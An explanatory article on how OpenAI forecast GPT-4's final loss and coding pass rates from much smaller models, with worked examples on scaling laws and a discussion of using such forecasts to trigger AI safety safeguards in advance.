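# OpenAI's advance predictions of GPT-4's performance and the case for AI safeguards triggered by forecasts

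## Forecasting a large AI model from small ones

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. Alongside the model's exam scores, OpenAI reported that it had predicted two measurements of GPT-4 in advance by extrapolating from much smaller models. One was GPT-4's final loss on a body of OpenAI's own code, where loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The other was GPT-4's success rate on most of the problems in a public set of programming exercises. In its launch announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI called the ability to predict and prepare for future capabilities "critical for safety".

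Several AI companies have since promised to add protections when their models reach certain dangerous abilities, but some protections take months to build. A developer that could forecast such an ability before training the model could commit to having the protections ready in time. Whether the GPT-4 predictions support such a commitment depends on exactly what OpenAI predicted and how well its method works for dangerous abilities.

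OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation, and its coding performance from models trained with at most a thousandth. Accounts of the predictions commonly give only the second figure, probably because the abstract of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives only that looser limit, which is true of both. The report gives the separate figures a few pages later. The difference matters because OpenAI extrapolated further for loss, the more abstract quantity, than for coding performance, which more closely resembles an ability.

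### Training, compute and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. During pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text, split into words and parts of words called tokens. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4 on public data, such as text from the internet, and on data it had licensed. It then fine-tuned the model using human judgments of its answers. This second stage is called post-training.

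Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × 10²³ operations. The term usually covers only the final run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*, for example, separately counts the experiments that lead up to it. OpenAI has never published the figure for GPT-4. One outside estimate, in the forum post *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, is 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If that is about right, the largest model used to predict GPT-4's loss took about 2 × 10²¹ operations to train, the scale of an ordinary research experiment at a large laboratory.

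Loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Using natural logarithms, a model that gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a model that gives it a probability of one in a thousand has a loss of 6.9. Lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because even the best reader can't always predict a writer's next word. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives this partial unpredictability of text as the reason that language models have an irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes.

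It is hard to tell from a model's loss what the model can do. Researchers therefore also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and call the scores downstream performance. MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. HumanEval, from which OpenAI took its coding problems, tests whether a model can write short functions in the programming language Python. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and 67.0% on HumanEval, compared with 70.0% and 48.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Loss and downstream performance generally improve together, but the same improvement in loss doesn't always bring the same improvement in downstream performance.

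### Why a power law gives a straight line

A quantity follows a power law when multiplying the input by some factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. For loss and compute, the power law applies only to the part of the loss above the irreducible floor. If L is the loss, C the training compute and L∞ the irreducible loss, then

L(C) = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

where C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from trained models. A fitted formula like this is a scaling law, and OpenAI used one of this general shape for GPT-4's loss. Subtracting L∞ from both sides and taking logarithms gives

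log(L − L∞) = α log C₀ − α log C

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. On axes where each step is a multiplication by ten, the results of small training runs fall along that line, and the forecaster extends it to the compute of the large run.

The subtraction matters more than it may seem. The figures below are invented, using an irreducible loss of 1.00 and an exponent α of 0.1.

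| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Total loss | Loss above the floor | Total loss as a share of the row above | Loss above the floor as a share of the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 10 | 1.79 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.63 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 1.40 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

The last column is constant, so the loss above the floor follows a straight line, but the total loss curves. A forecaster who ignored the floor and drew a straight line through the first two totals would predict a loss of 1.30 for the largest run, when the true value is 1.40. In practice, the forecaster doesn't know the floor beforehand and has to estimate it, along with everything else, from the small runs.

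No theorem guarantees that a trend line fitted to small models will hold for a large one. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Extrapolation assumes that the large run belongs to the same regime as the small ones.

### How scaling laws developed

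Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, made the first broad study of the pattern. Working at the Chinese technology company Baidu, they trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on successively larger slices of a dataset, each about twice the size of the last. Error fell as a power law in all four fields, but much more slowly than existing theory suggested, which was an exponent of at least 0.5. At 0.5, ten times more data cuts the error by about two thirds. Their word-level language models had an exponent of about 0.066, so ten times more data cut the loss by only 14%. Better model designs reduced the error but did not increase the exponent.

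The same group also outlined the range over which the power law holds. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing; their image classifiers stayed near chance until they had roughly 25 pictures of each kind of object. With more data, error falls as a power law until it reaches a floor of irreducible error. A small run helps predict a large one only if its model already does better than guessing.

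Three years later Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied the Transformer, the architecture GPT-4 uses. They found that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the training compute, as long as neither of the other two is a bottleneck. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by only about 5%, and the model's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference. Their formulas allowed the loss to keep falling toward zero, though they noted that the trend would have to flatten before then.

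Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) added a floor to the predicted loss in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They fitted a power law plus a constant, the irreducible loss, to results from models of images, video and mathematical problems. For language they used results from GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, but still could not estimate the irreducible loss meaningfully because the curve had not flattened enough. They also found an early sign that loss can be an incomplete measure of usefulness. When they fine-tuned their image models to classify pictures, larger models kept getting better at it even where the original loss had almost levelled off.

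Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) then showed, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that a smooth trend can still mislead developers. They studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times more compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times more text. After training over 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times. If compute grows a thousandfold, the model becomes about 170 times larger under the first rule and about 32 times larger under the second.

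They tested their rule on one large model, Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of benchmarks. Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the disagreement with the earlier work to the learning rate schedule, which controls how quickly parameter adjustments shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs, which made shorter training look less effective than it was. Many of their models were also very small, and the trend curved slightly at larger sizes.

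Later work has mostly upheld the correction. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers have reproduced the result and found that it holds under sizable perturbations. The exact numbers have proved less reliable. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods, and a reanalysis, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), found that the formula from one of them did not fit their data. By the time OpenAI trained GPT-4, the existence of smooth trends was well established, but the fitted constants, and the advice people drew from them, had proved sensitive to how the small runs were done.

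### Why a developer forecasts its largest run

With a small model, a researcher can try dozens of settings and keep the best. Hoffmann and colleagues note that at the largest scale, it is typically feasible to train a model only once. OpenAI gives the same reason for its work on prediction. Extensive tuning of a model like GPT-4 was not feasible, so the company built training methods that behave similarly at many sizes and experimented on small models. Ten small runs, each using a ten-thousandth of the large model's compute, add 0.1 percent to the compute needed for the large run.

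A forecast also serves as a check on the engineering. If the loss of a large run comes out above the predicted line, something may be wrong with the software or the settings. When Hestness and colleagues saw their largest language models drift off the trend, they took it as a sign of poor tuning, adjusted the batch size and learning rate, and closed much of the gap. OpenAI's immediate purpose was also to check its engineering. Predicting loss is enough for that, but planning safeguards requires predicting what the finished model will be able to do.

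### Safety frameworks and their triggers

A frontier AI safety framework sets out how a company will test its most advanced models for severe risks and respond to the results. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have followed. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that OpenAI would score each risk as low, medium, high or critical, release only models that scored medium or below after protections, and stop developing any model whose risk it could not bring below critical. Forecasting was part of the plan from the start, and the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* lists it alongside tracking, evaluating and mitigating catastrophic risks.

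Most frameworks use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says stronger safeguards are needed. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve company frameworks.

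The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also describes thresholds based on training compute rather than capability. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, so a compute threshold needs no forecast of ability. With a capability threshold, the developer must either wait and test the model or predict the result.

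These options give two kinds of rule. An observed trigger requires safeguards once testing shows that a model has reached a threshold. Amazon's framework, as METR quotes it, has the development team apply safeguards at that point. A forecast trigger requires safeguards once the developer predicts that a model will reach the threshold.

Suppose that a threshold calls for a nine-month security upgrade to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. The developer trains a model from January to the end of June, tests it in July, and finds that it is over the threshold. Under an observed trigger, work on the upgrade begins in July and finishes the following April. Until then the developer either keeps a dangerous model behind inadequate security or deletes the weights and waits. To have the upgrade working by the end of June, the developer would have had to start it at the beginning of the previous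 October, three months before training began. At that point there was no model to test, and smaller models were the only direct evidence of what it would be able to do.

Although the nine months are invented, the problem is real. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) published a long list of security controls for its next level of protection, many already in place and others still planned. They included requiring several people to approve any access to the model weights, vetting the suppliers of employees' computers, and using decoy weights to expose intruders. A company cannot install all these controls in the week after a worrying test.

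Acting on a forecast also has risks. If the forecast is too high, the developer spends nine months on security that the model did not yet need, and may delay other work to do it. If it is too low, the developer is no better off than if it had waited for the observed trigger, and may be more confident than it should be.

Some existing rules fall between the two kinds. Anthropic counts its threshold for automated research as met if, among other conditions, it comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of AI progress. The word "expect" allows a prediction to take the place of a measurement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in 2026, describes a different precaution. The company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because its tests could not rule that out. OpenAI then needs less evidence to act, but the evidence still comes largely from testing a model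 that exists, and in the example above the nine months would still begin in July.

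## The prediction of GPT-4's final loss

In the two years before GPT-4's release, OpenAI rebuilt its entire training system. It trained GPT-3.5 as a first test run, then found and fixed some bugs. The GPT-4 run that followed was "unprecedentedly stable" by the company's own standards, and GPT-4 became its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict.

The loss prediction tested that system. OpenAI could not tune a training run as large as GPT-4's by trial and error, so it had designed the system to behave predictably at every size.

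### How OpenAI made the prediction

OpenAI started from models that it had trained by the same method as GPT-4, none of them with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. (Its own phrase is "at most 10,000x less compute", which taken literally would make a ten-thousandth the minimum, but it evidently means the maximum.) It took each model's final loss on a body of code and fitted the formula

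L(C) = aC^b + c

This is the earlier power law with a floor in different notation. OpenAI estimated the constants a, b and c from the small models. The constant c is the irreducible loss, and b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI's plot measures compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so for GPT-4 both C and C^b equal 1, and the forecast is a + c.

OpenAI took the formula from Henighan and colleagues, who interpreted the first term as an estimate of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. This interpretation depends on the assumption that an infinitely large Transformer with unlimited data would model the text exactly, which nobody can check directly.

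The code came from OpenAI's internal codebase, which was large, convenient and absent from the training data. That matters because a model can score well on text it has already seen by memorising it. In a later conversation about training GPT-4.5, excerpted in the web notes *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff explained that if the test text is too similar to the training text, a change that only helps the model memorise will seem to make it smarter. They knew their codebase was not on the internet, and at the time of that conversation they still considered it their best test of this kind.

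However, a forecast of loss on one company's code applies only to that code. Henighan and colleagues fitted loss against compute for different kinds of data and found exponents ranging from 0.048 for language to 0.19 for very small images. To forecast GPT-4's loss on medical articles, for example, OpenAI would have had to measure the small models' loss on those articles and fit the curve again.

OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any partial results from it. Partial results would have made the task much easier, because the early part of a run's loss curve is strong evidence of the final loss. OpenAI based the forecast entirely on the small models, so it could have made the same forecast before the run, but it does not report doing so. Forecasting after the start is acceptable in a test of engineering, but a developer that needs months to prepare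 a safeguard would want the forecast earlier.

OpenAI reports that the fitted curve predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy", though it gives no figure for the error. In its plot, GPT-4's loss is a little over one bit per word. Loss is measured in bits when the logarithm has base 2, so a model that gave every correct word a probability of one half would have a loss of one bit per word.

### A worked example

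OpenAI did not publish its constants, so this example uses illustrative values of a = 0.25, b = −0.07 and c = 1.0, with GPT-4's compute set to 1. The last column shows the result of leaving out the floor and drawing a pure power law through the two small runs.

| Compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Pure power law through the two small runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.66 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
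| 1/10,000 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.17 |

As in the earlier example, leaving out the floor makes the forecast too low. Total loss falls by about 11% between the two small runs. Under a pure power law, it would fall by the same percentage with each further hundredfold increase in compute, but on the true curve the percentage shrinks each time.

An error of 0.08 matters because loss falls so slowly with compute that a small difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute. With these constants, a model would need more than 200 times GPT-4's compute to reach a loss of 1.17, which was more than anyone could then afford. A forecaster who ignored the floor would have predicted that loss for GPT-4.

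The small runs give only faint evidence of the floor. Suppose the forecaster adds a third run at 1/100,000 of GPT-4's compute. Its loss on the true curve is 1.560, while the pure power law through the other two runs gives 1.564. The forecaster has to notice this gap of less than 0.005 to avoid an error of 0.08 at full scale. If repeated runs of the same model vary by more than that gap, one extra run won't establish whether the curve has a floor.

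*Predict before you train* (2026), a study of models for particle physics, encountered this problem when it fitted a curve with a floor to a range of small runs. The estimated floor varied from 0 to about 0.2 depending on the fitting method and which runs were included, yet the curve matched the data almost equally well throughout. Theory implies that the true floor is above zero.

An error in the floor causes a smaller error in the prediction. In the example, a forecaster who wrongly set the floor at 0.9 and fitted the rest of the curve to the same two runs would predict 1.23 for the large model, and one who set it at 1.1 would predict 1.27. Both are close to the true 1.25 because the fitted exponent changes to compensate for most of the mistake. This helps to explain how a loss forecast can succeed even when the irreducible loss is uncertain. The compensation weakens as the target gets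 further from the fitted runs, and eventually the forecast depends almost entirely on the floor.

### The role of tuning

OpenAI writes that power laws are thought to describe the final loss of "properly-trained" models. Before training, a developer chooses many settings called hyperparameters, including the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters, and the batch size, which is how much text the model processes before each update. A model with badly chosen settings ends up with a higher loss than it could have reached with the same compute. Bad settings can therefore make the large model's loss higher than forecast, or make the forecast itself wrong if the small models it is based on were trained with them.

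The best settings for a small model do not reliably work for a large one. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image classifiers of different widths (the number of units in each layer). As the width grew from 256 to 8,192, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The widest network performed very badly, or failed to train at all, at the narrowest network's best learning rate. They found the same kind of shift in Transformers.

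Their remedy adjusts the initial size of the parameters and the learning rate of each layer according to the network's width, so that an update changes every layer by a similar amount however wide the network is. The best settings then stay nearly the same as the model grows, so a developer can tune a small model and use its settings for a large one. Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the large model's pre-training.

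OpenAI may well have used this technique or a similar one for GPT-4. Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor, David Farhi and Nick Ryder, who co-wrote the paper, had leading roles in GPT-4's optimisation or architecture. But the technical report cites the paper only alongside some thirty other background works, and OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's training method.

Other researchers have shown that the technique makes loss easier to forecast. *nanoLM* (2023) used it to predict, from models with at most 3.4 billion parameters, the loss a 52-billion-parameter model would have early in its training. With the standard setup, the small models' losses did not fit a scaling law well.

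### Why loss forecasts can fail

*Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) describes two proposed training recipes whose loss at first followed a fitted power law. One diverged from its predicted curve before compute had grown tenfold, and the other before it had grown thirtyfold. The paper contrasts these failures with OpenAI's successful prediction across a 10,000-fold increase in compute and notes that the techniques and conditions that made it possible "remain unclear".

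Poor tuning is probably the most common cause. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much tuning a scaling law requires. They trained models at seven sizes from 4 million to 268 million parameters, trying many random combinations of settings at each size. They fitted the law to the best results from the four smallest sizes (up to 34 million parameters), checked their choices on the next two, and kept the largest for the final test.

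With 4 combinations per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were too noisy for a reliable estimate. With 64, the law appeared but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. The law fitted to the full search predicted the loss of the 268-million-parameter models with a typical error of about 0.004 bits per character. Other choices researchers often argue about, such as which parameters to count, made little difference.

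Small models need so much tuning because few combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a handful of settings at each size will therefore tend to get unrepresentatively bad results from the smallest models. Thorough searches at these sizes take relatively little compute, though. Lourie and colleagues estimate that a single run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million.

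Extrapolation then magnifies whatever errors remain. When the floor is known, the fitted law is a straight line in logarithms, and Lourie and colleagues use a standard result for such lines to find how an error in any one run affects the forecast. The error is multiplied by

h = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u − ū) / S

where K is the number of runs, u is the logarithm of the run's compute, ū is the average of u over all the runs, u* is the logarithm of the target's compute, and S is the sum of the squared distances of the runs from ū.

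Suppose there are five small runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and the largest has a ten-thousandth of the target's compute. For the largest run, h is 1.4, so if its loss above the floor is 5% too high, the forecast for the target's loss above the floor will be about 7% too high. For the middle run, h is only 0.2, and the same error raises the forecast by about 1%. For the smallest run, h is −1. A 5% error there makes the line look steeper than it is, and the forecast comes out about 5% too low. Since the smallest models are also the hardest to tune, carelessly tuned small runs will tend to make the forecast loss for the large model too low.

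In practice the floor (the irreducible loss) has to be estimated, which adds to the error. Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit on separate samples of 128 runs at each of the four smallest sizes. The curves agreed closely near the data but separated further out, because their estimates of the floor varied widely. Zhao and Ren (2026) draw the same distinction in a technical note in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. Because the exponent is uncertain, the forecast becomes less reliable with each further multiplication of compute, and having to estimate the floor adds more uncertainty.

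These findings make OpenAI's result look more impressive because OpenAI extrapolated much further. Lourie and colleagues' final test used only about 64 times as much compute as their fitted runs, while OpenAI extrapolated to at least 10,000 times as much. But the result also looks less surprising, because OpenAI worked from much larger models. If the outside estimate of GPT-4's compute is about right, the largest of OpenAI's small runs used more than a hundred times as much compute as Lourie and colleagues' largest. Models of that size are probably much easier to tune, and a company preparing its flagship model has the resources to tune them carefully.

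Even with careful tuning, a forecast can be wrong if the large run becomes unstable. The loss can rise suddenly and may not fully recover, and a curve fitted to stable small runs doesn't account for this. Even experienced staff can find it hard to tell a real problem from a harmless one. In the excerpts in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's team described watching loss curves throughout the GPT-4.5 run, and one member estimated that about half of the alarming moments turned out to be nothing.

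Finally, a forecast can fail because the developer changes something between the small runs and the large one. Zhao and Ren point out that changing the data or the optimisation method can alter the curve, so even a perfect fit to the small runs describes the wrong one. OpenAI guarded against this by training its small models with the same methodology as GPT-4.

That condition can be hard to keep as models grow. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same system as GPT-4, because no single computing cluster was large enough. The team also said that data, rather than compute, had begun to limit some aspects of training. A curve fitted to small models that had enough data may not apply to a large model that runs short of it. The success with GPT-4 is therefore good evidence about forecasts made under the same conditions,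 but a developer has to test the method again when the conditions change.

### What the successful prediction established

The close match between GPT-4's final loss and OpenAI's prediction was good evidence that the methods OpenAI had developed on small models worked at full size, and that no serious fault in the software, hardware or data had raised the loss. The evidence isn't conclusive, because if the small runs had led OpenAI to predict too high a loss, a large run that went slightly wrong could still have matched the prediction. But such a close match across a ten-thousandfold gap in compute is unlikely to be a coincidence.

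Even an accurate forecast of 1.25 bits per word does not show whether a model can write a working program, let alone help someone build a weapon. The GPT-4.5 team was confident that lower loss brings greater intelligence, but the improvements came in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". In March 2023 OpenAI wrote that it had learned to predict loss but was only starting to develop ways to predict more interpretable measures. Its first example was the rate at which GPT-4 would solve coding problems.

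## The prediction of GPT-4's coding pass rates

A model's pass rate on a coding problem is the probability that a single sampled answer passes the problem's tests. Pass rates measure ability more directly than loss does, because the tests check whether a program works. OpenAI measured the pass rates of models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, fitted a curve to them and extended it to GPT-4. This forecast required more choices than the loss forecast, because OpenAI had to decide which problems to include, how to group them and how to average the results.

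### The problems

The problems came from HumanEval, which Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test Codex, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on public code. Each of its 164 problems gives the model the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and a testing program runs the result against an average of 7.7 tests. Any program that passes them all counts as correct, however it is written.

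Some of the problems are about as hard as simple software interview questions, but the difficulty varies a lot. The 12-billion-parameter Codex had a pass rate of 90% on adding one to every number in a list, 17% on adding up the odd numbers in a list's even positions, and 0.5% on undoing a simple scrambling of text.

Chen and colleagues also found that Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each and only one had to pass. A weak model's occasional successes let forecasters measure progress that a single attempt would usually miss. The pass rates of different sizes of Codex followed a smooth S-shaped curve when Chen and colleagues plotted them against the logarithm of model size.

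A pass rate also depends on how the tester samples the answers, mainly on the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. For one Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single answer and 0.8 for a hundred. A forecaster therefore has to use the same settings for every model on the curve.

### How OpenAI made the forecast

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six buckets by difficulty, using the results of smaller models. That makes about 25 problems per bucket on average. It recorded a forecast for each bucket before GPT-4 finished training. The formula was

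−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where E is the average over the problems in the bucket, C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants estimated from the small models. The logarithm of a pass rate below 100% is negative, so the minus sign makes the left side positive. It is zero for a model that always passes and grows as the model gets worse. Taking logarithms of both sides again gives a straight line with slope −k, which the forecaster extends to GPT-4's compute just as in the loss forecast. There is no floor this time, so the formula implies that with enough compute a model would pass every time.

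Averaging over a bucket of problems helps because performance on individual problems is erratic. OpenAI noted that performance on a single problem may occasionally get worse as models grow.

The average log pass rate can't be calculated if one of the small models never solves one of the problems, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore used only combinations of problems and models in which every model solved every problem at least once, given a large number of attempts. A forecaster can meet this condition by dropping a hard problem or a weak model. OpenAI hypothesized that the formula holds for all the problems in HumanEval, but it could test this only on problems that its small models sometimes solved.

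Two problems from a later attempt to reproduce the method show why it helps to sort by difficulty. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured pass rates on HumanEval for a series of small models. Between the smallest model and one with 1.5 billion parameters, the pass rate rose from 0.4% to 80% on an easy problem and from zero to 0.8% on a hard one. Almost all the improvement in the average of the two comes from the easy problem. Once its pass rate is close to 100%, any further improvement has to come from the hard problem, about which the small models provide very little evidence.

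Hu and colleagues understood OpenAI's buckets as a way to stop easy problems from distorting the forecast for hard ones. With logarithms, the hard problems dominate instead. At 1.5 billion parameters, the easy problem adds 0.2 to the sum of negative logarithms and the hard one adds 4.8. A bucket of similar problems avoids both distortions. Nobody seems to have measured how much the sorting contributed to OpenAI's success, and *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) lists it as a question for future work.

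### Where the formula comes from

OpenAI presented the formula as a pattern it had found in its data. Hu and colleagues derived a very similar formula from the scaling law for loss, given some simplifying assumptions.

A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the probability that it writes one particular answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens. Since loss is a negative logarithm, multiplying probabilities is the same as adding losses. For an answer of n tokens,

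P(answer) = exp(−(L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ))

where L₁ is the loss on the first token, and so on. Hu and colleagues then assume that the loss on each token falls towards zero as a power law in model size, with the same exponent for every token. If N is the number of parameters, the loss on token i is cᵢN^(−α). Adding up the tokens gives

P(answer) = exp(−cN^(−α))

where c is the sum of the cᵢ. They also assume that one correct answer is much more likely than all the others, so that its probability is roughly the pass rate.

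The negative logarithm of this probability is cN^(−α), which has the same form as OpenAI's formula with model size in place of compute. (Here α is the exponent, but in OpenAI's formula α is the multiplier and k is the exponent.) A formula in terms of model size is easy to convert to one in terms of compute if the developer increases the two together in a regular way. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size as the square root of compute, which makes the exponent for compute half the exponent for model size.

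The derivation also explains why pass rates can rise so much when the loss changes only slightly. Suppose a correct answer has 100 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 95.1%, its loss is 0.05 per token, or 5 for the whole answer, and it writes the answer correctly only 0.7% of the time. If the probability rises to 99.5%, the total loss falls to 0.5 and the model succeeds 61% of the time.

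The assumptions are rough. Most programming problems have many correct answers, and Hu and colleagues say that this generally makes it impossible to calculate a pass rate from the probability of one reference solution. The assumption that loss falls to zero is also doubtful when several tokens would work equally well. Even an excellent programmer can't predict whether a colleague will name a variable "total" or "result", so the loss on that token will stay above zero. The derivation makes OpenAI's formula plausible, but the case for using it depends on how well it fits real models.

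### A worked example

OpenAI did not publish its constants, so this example uses α = 0.5 and k = 0.2. It sets GPT-4's compute to 1 and uses natural logarithms. The "typical pass rate" is e raised to the mean logarithm of the pass rate. The last column gives the number of attempts needed to measure that pass rate on one problem with a standard error of 10% of its value.

| Compute (GPT-4 = 1) | Negative mean log pass rate | Typical pass rate | Attempts needed |
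|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100,000 | 5.00 | 0.7% | 14,700 |
| 1/10,000 | 3.15 | 4.3% | 2,200 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.99 | 13.7% | 630 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 61% | 65 |

The best small model succeeds about one time in seven, and the forecast is that the large model will succeed three times in five. This would be hard to guess from the pass rates alone, because they rise by 3.6 percentage points over the first tenfold increase in compute and by 9.4 over the second. In the second column, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the value by 0.63.

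The forecast depends heavily on the exponent k. Starting from the right value at a thousandth of the compute, a forecaster who estimated k as 0.15 would predict a pass rate of 49% for the large model, while an estimate of 0.25 would give 70%. To narrow this range, the forecaster needs accurate pass rates for the smallest models, which are the hardest to measure.

### Why low pass rates need many samples

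A tester estimates a pass rate by sampling many answers and counting how many pass. The precision depends mostly on the number of passes. When the pass rate is low, the tester needs roughly 100 passes to get a standard error of about 10% of the estimate. At a pass rate of 0.7%, that takes nearly 15,000 attempts on a single problem.

The 200 attempts per problem that Chen and colleagues used would be too few for such a weak model. With a true pass rate of 0.7%, there is a 26% chance that all 200 would fail, giving a measured pass rate of zero, which has no logarithm. The number of attempts needed also rises exponentially with the negative logarithm of the pass rate. At a value of 5, the model needs about 150 attempts on average for one success, and at a value of 10 it needs about 22,000. Hu and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 attempts on each HumanEval problem, but their three smallest models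 never solved the hard problem described above.

A forecast doesn't always need a standard error as small as 10%. On the logarithmic scale, a 10% error in the pass rate changes a value of 5 by only about 0.1, and errors on different problems partly cancel in the average. Getting no passes at all is a more serious difficulty.

OpenAI dealt with this difficulty by keeping only the problems that every model solved at least once, but this filter can introduce a bias. Suppose a small model has a true pass rate of 0.1% on each of several problems and gets 500 attempts at each. It will solve about 40% of them at least once. For those problems, the estimated pass rate will be at least 1 in 500, or 0.2%, twice the true rate. Keeping only those problems makes the weakest models look better than they are, which flattens the curve and makes the forecast for the large model too low. The bias almost disappears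 with enough attempts per problem, but OpenAI described its sample budget only as "large".

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI published the result for one bucket, the third easiest. According to the plot's title, this bucket contains 23 problems, which is 14% of HumanEval. The smallest models on the plot used about a millionth of GPT-4's compute, and GPT-4's result falls very close to the fitted curve. OpenAI called the predictions for this bucket "very accurate" but did not give a figure for the error.

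OpenAI did not plot its predictions for the other five buckets but said they "performed almost as well", which implies that the published prediction was the most accurate of the six. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. OpenAI did not say by how much or suggest a reason.

The miss is surprising because the easiest problems should have provided the best data. Small models solve them often, so their pass rates take little compute to measure. One possible explanation is that the formula has no floor on the failure rate. If a problem's description is ambiguous, or random sampling occasionally produces a wrong token, the pass rate will level off below 100%. A formula that allows the pass rate to reach 100% will then be too optimistic, especially for the easiest problems, where the forecast is close to 100%.

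Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a version of the formula with a floor. They used Pythia, a family of openly available models with up to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school mathematics. For single attempts, the estimated floor on the negative logarithm of the pass rate was about 2, which implies that more compute would never raise the pass rate above roughly 14%. The floor shrank to almost nothing when each model had about 100 attempts per problem.

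GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K, so the 14% limit can't come from the problems themselves. GPT-4 did have an advantage, because OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's training problems in its training data and prompted it to write out its reasoning. The limit may reflect the data and methods used to train Pythia, or it may be a poor estimate. A forecaster who adds a floor to the pass-rate formula therefore faces the same difficulty as with loss, because small models may not provide enough information to estimate the floor.

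Schaeffer and colleagues also found that their single-attempt forecasts were reliable only when the largest of the small models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute, while OpenAI succeeded with a thousandth. The comparison isn't exact, because Schaeffer and colleagues did not sort the problems by difficulty and took the logarithm of the average pass rate, whereas OpenAI averaged the logarithms.

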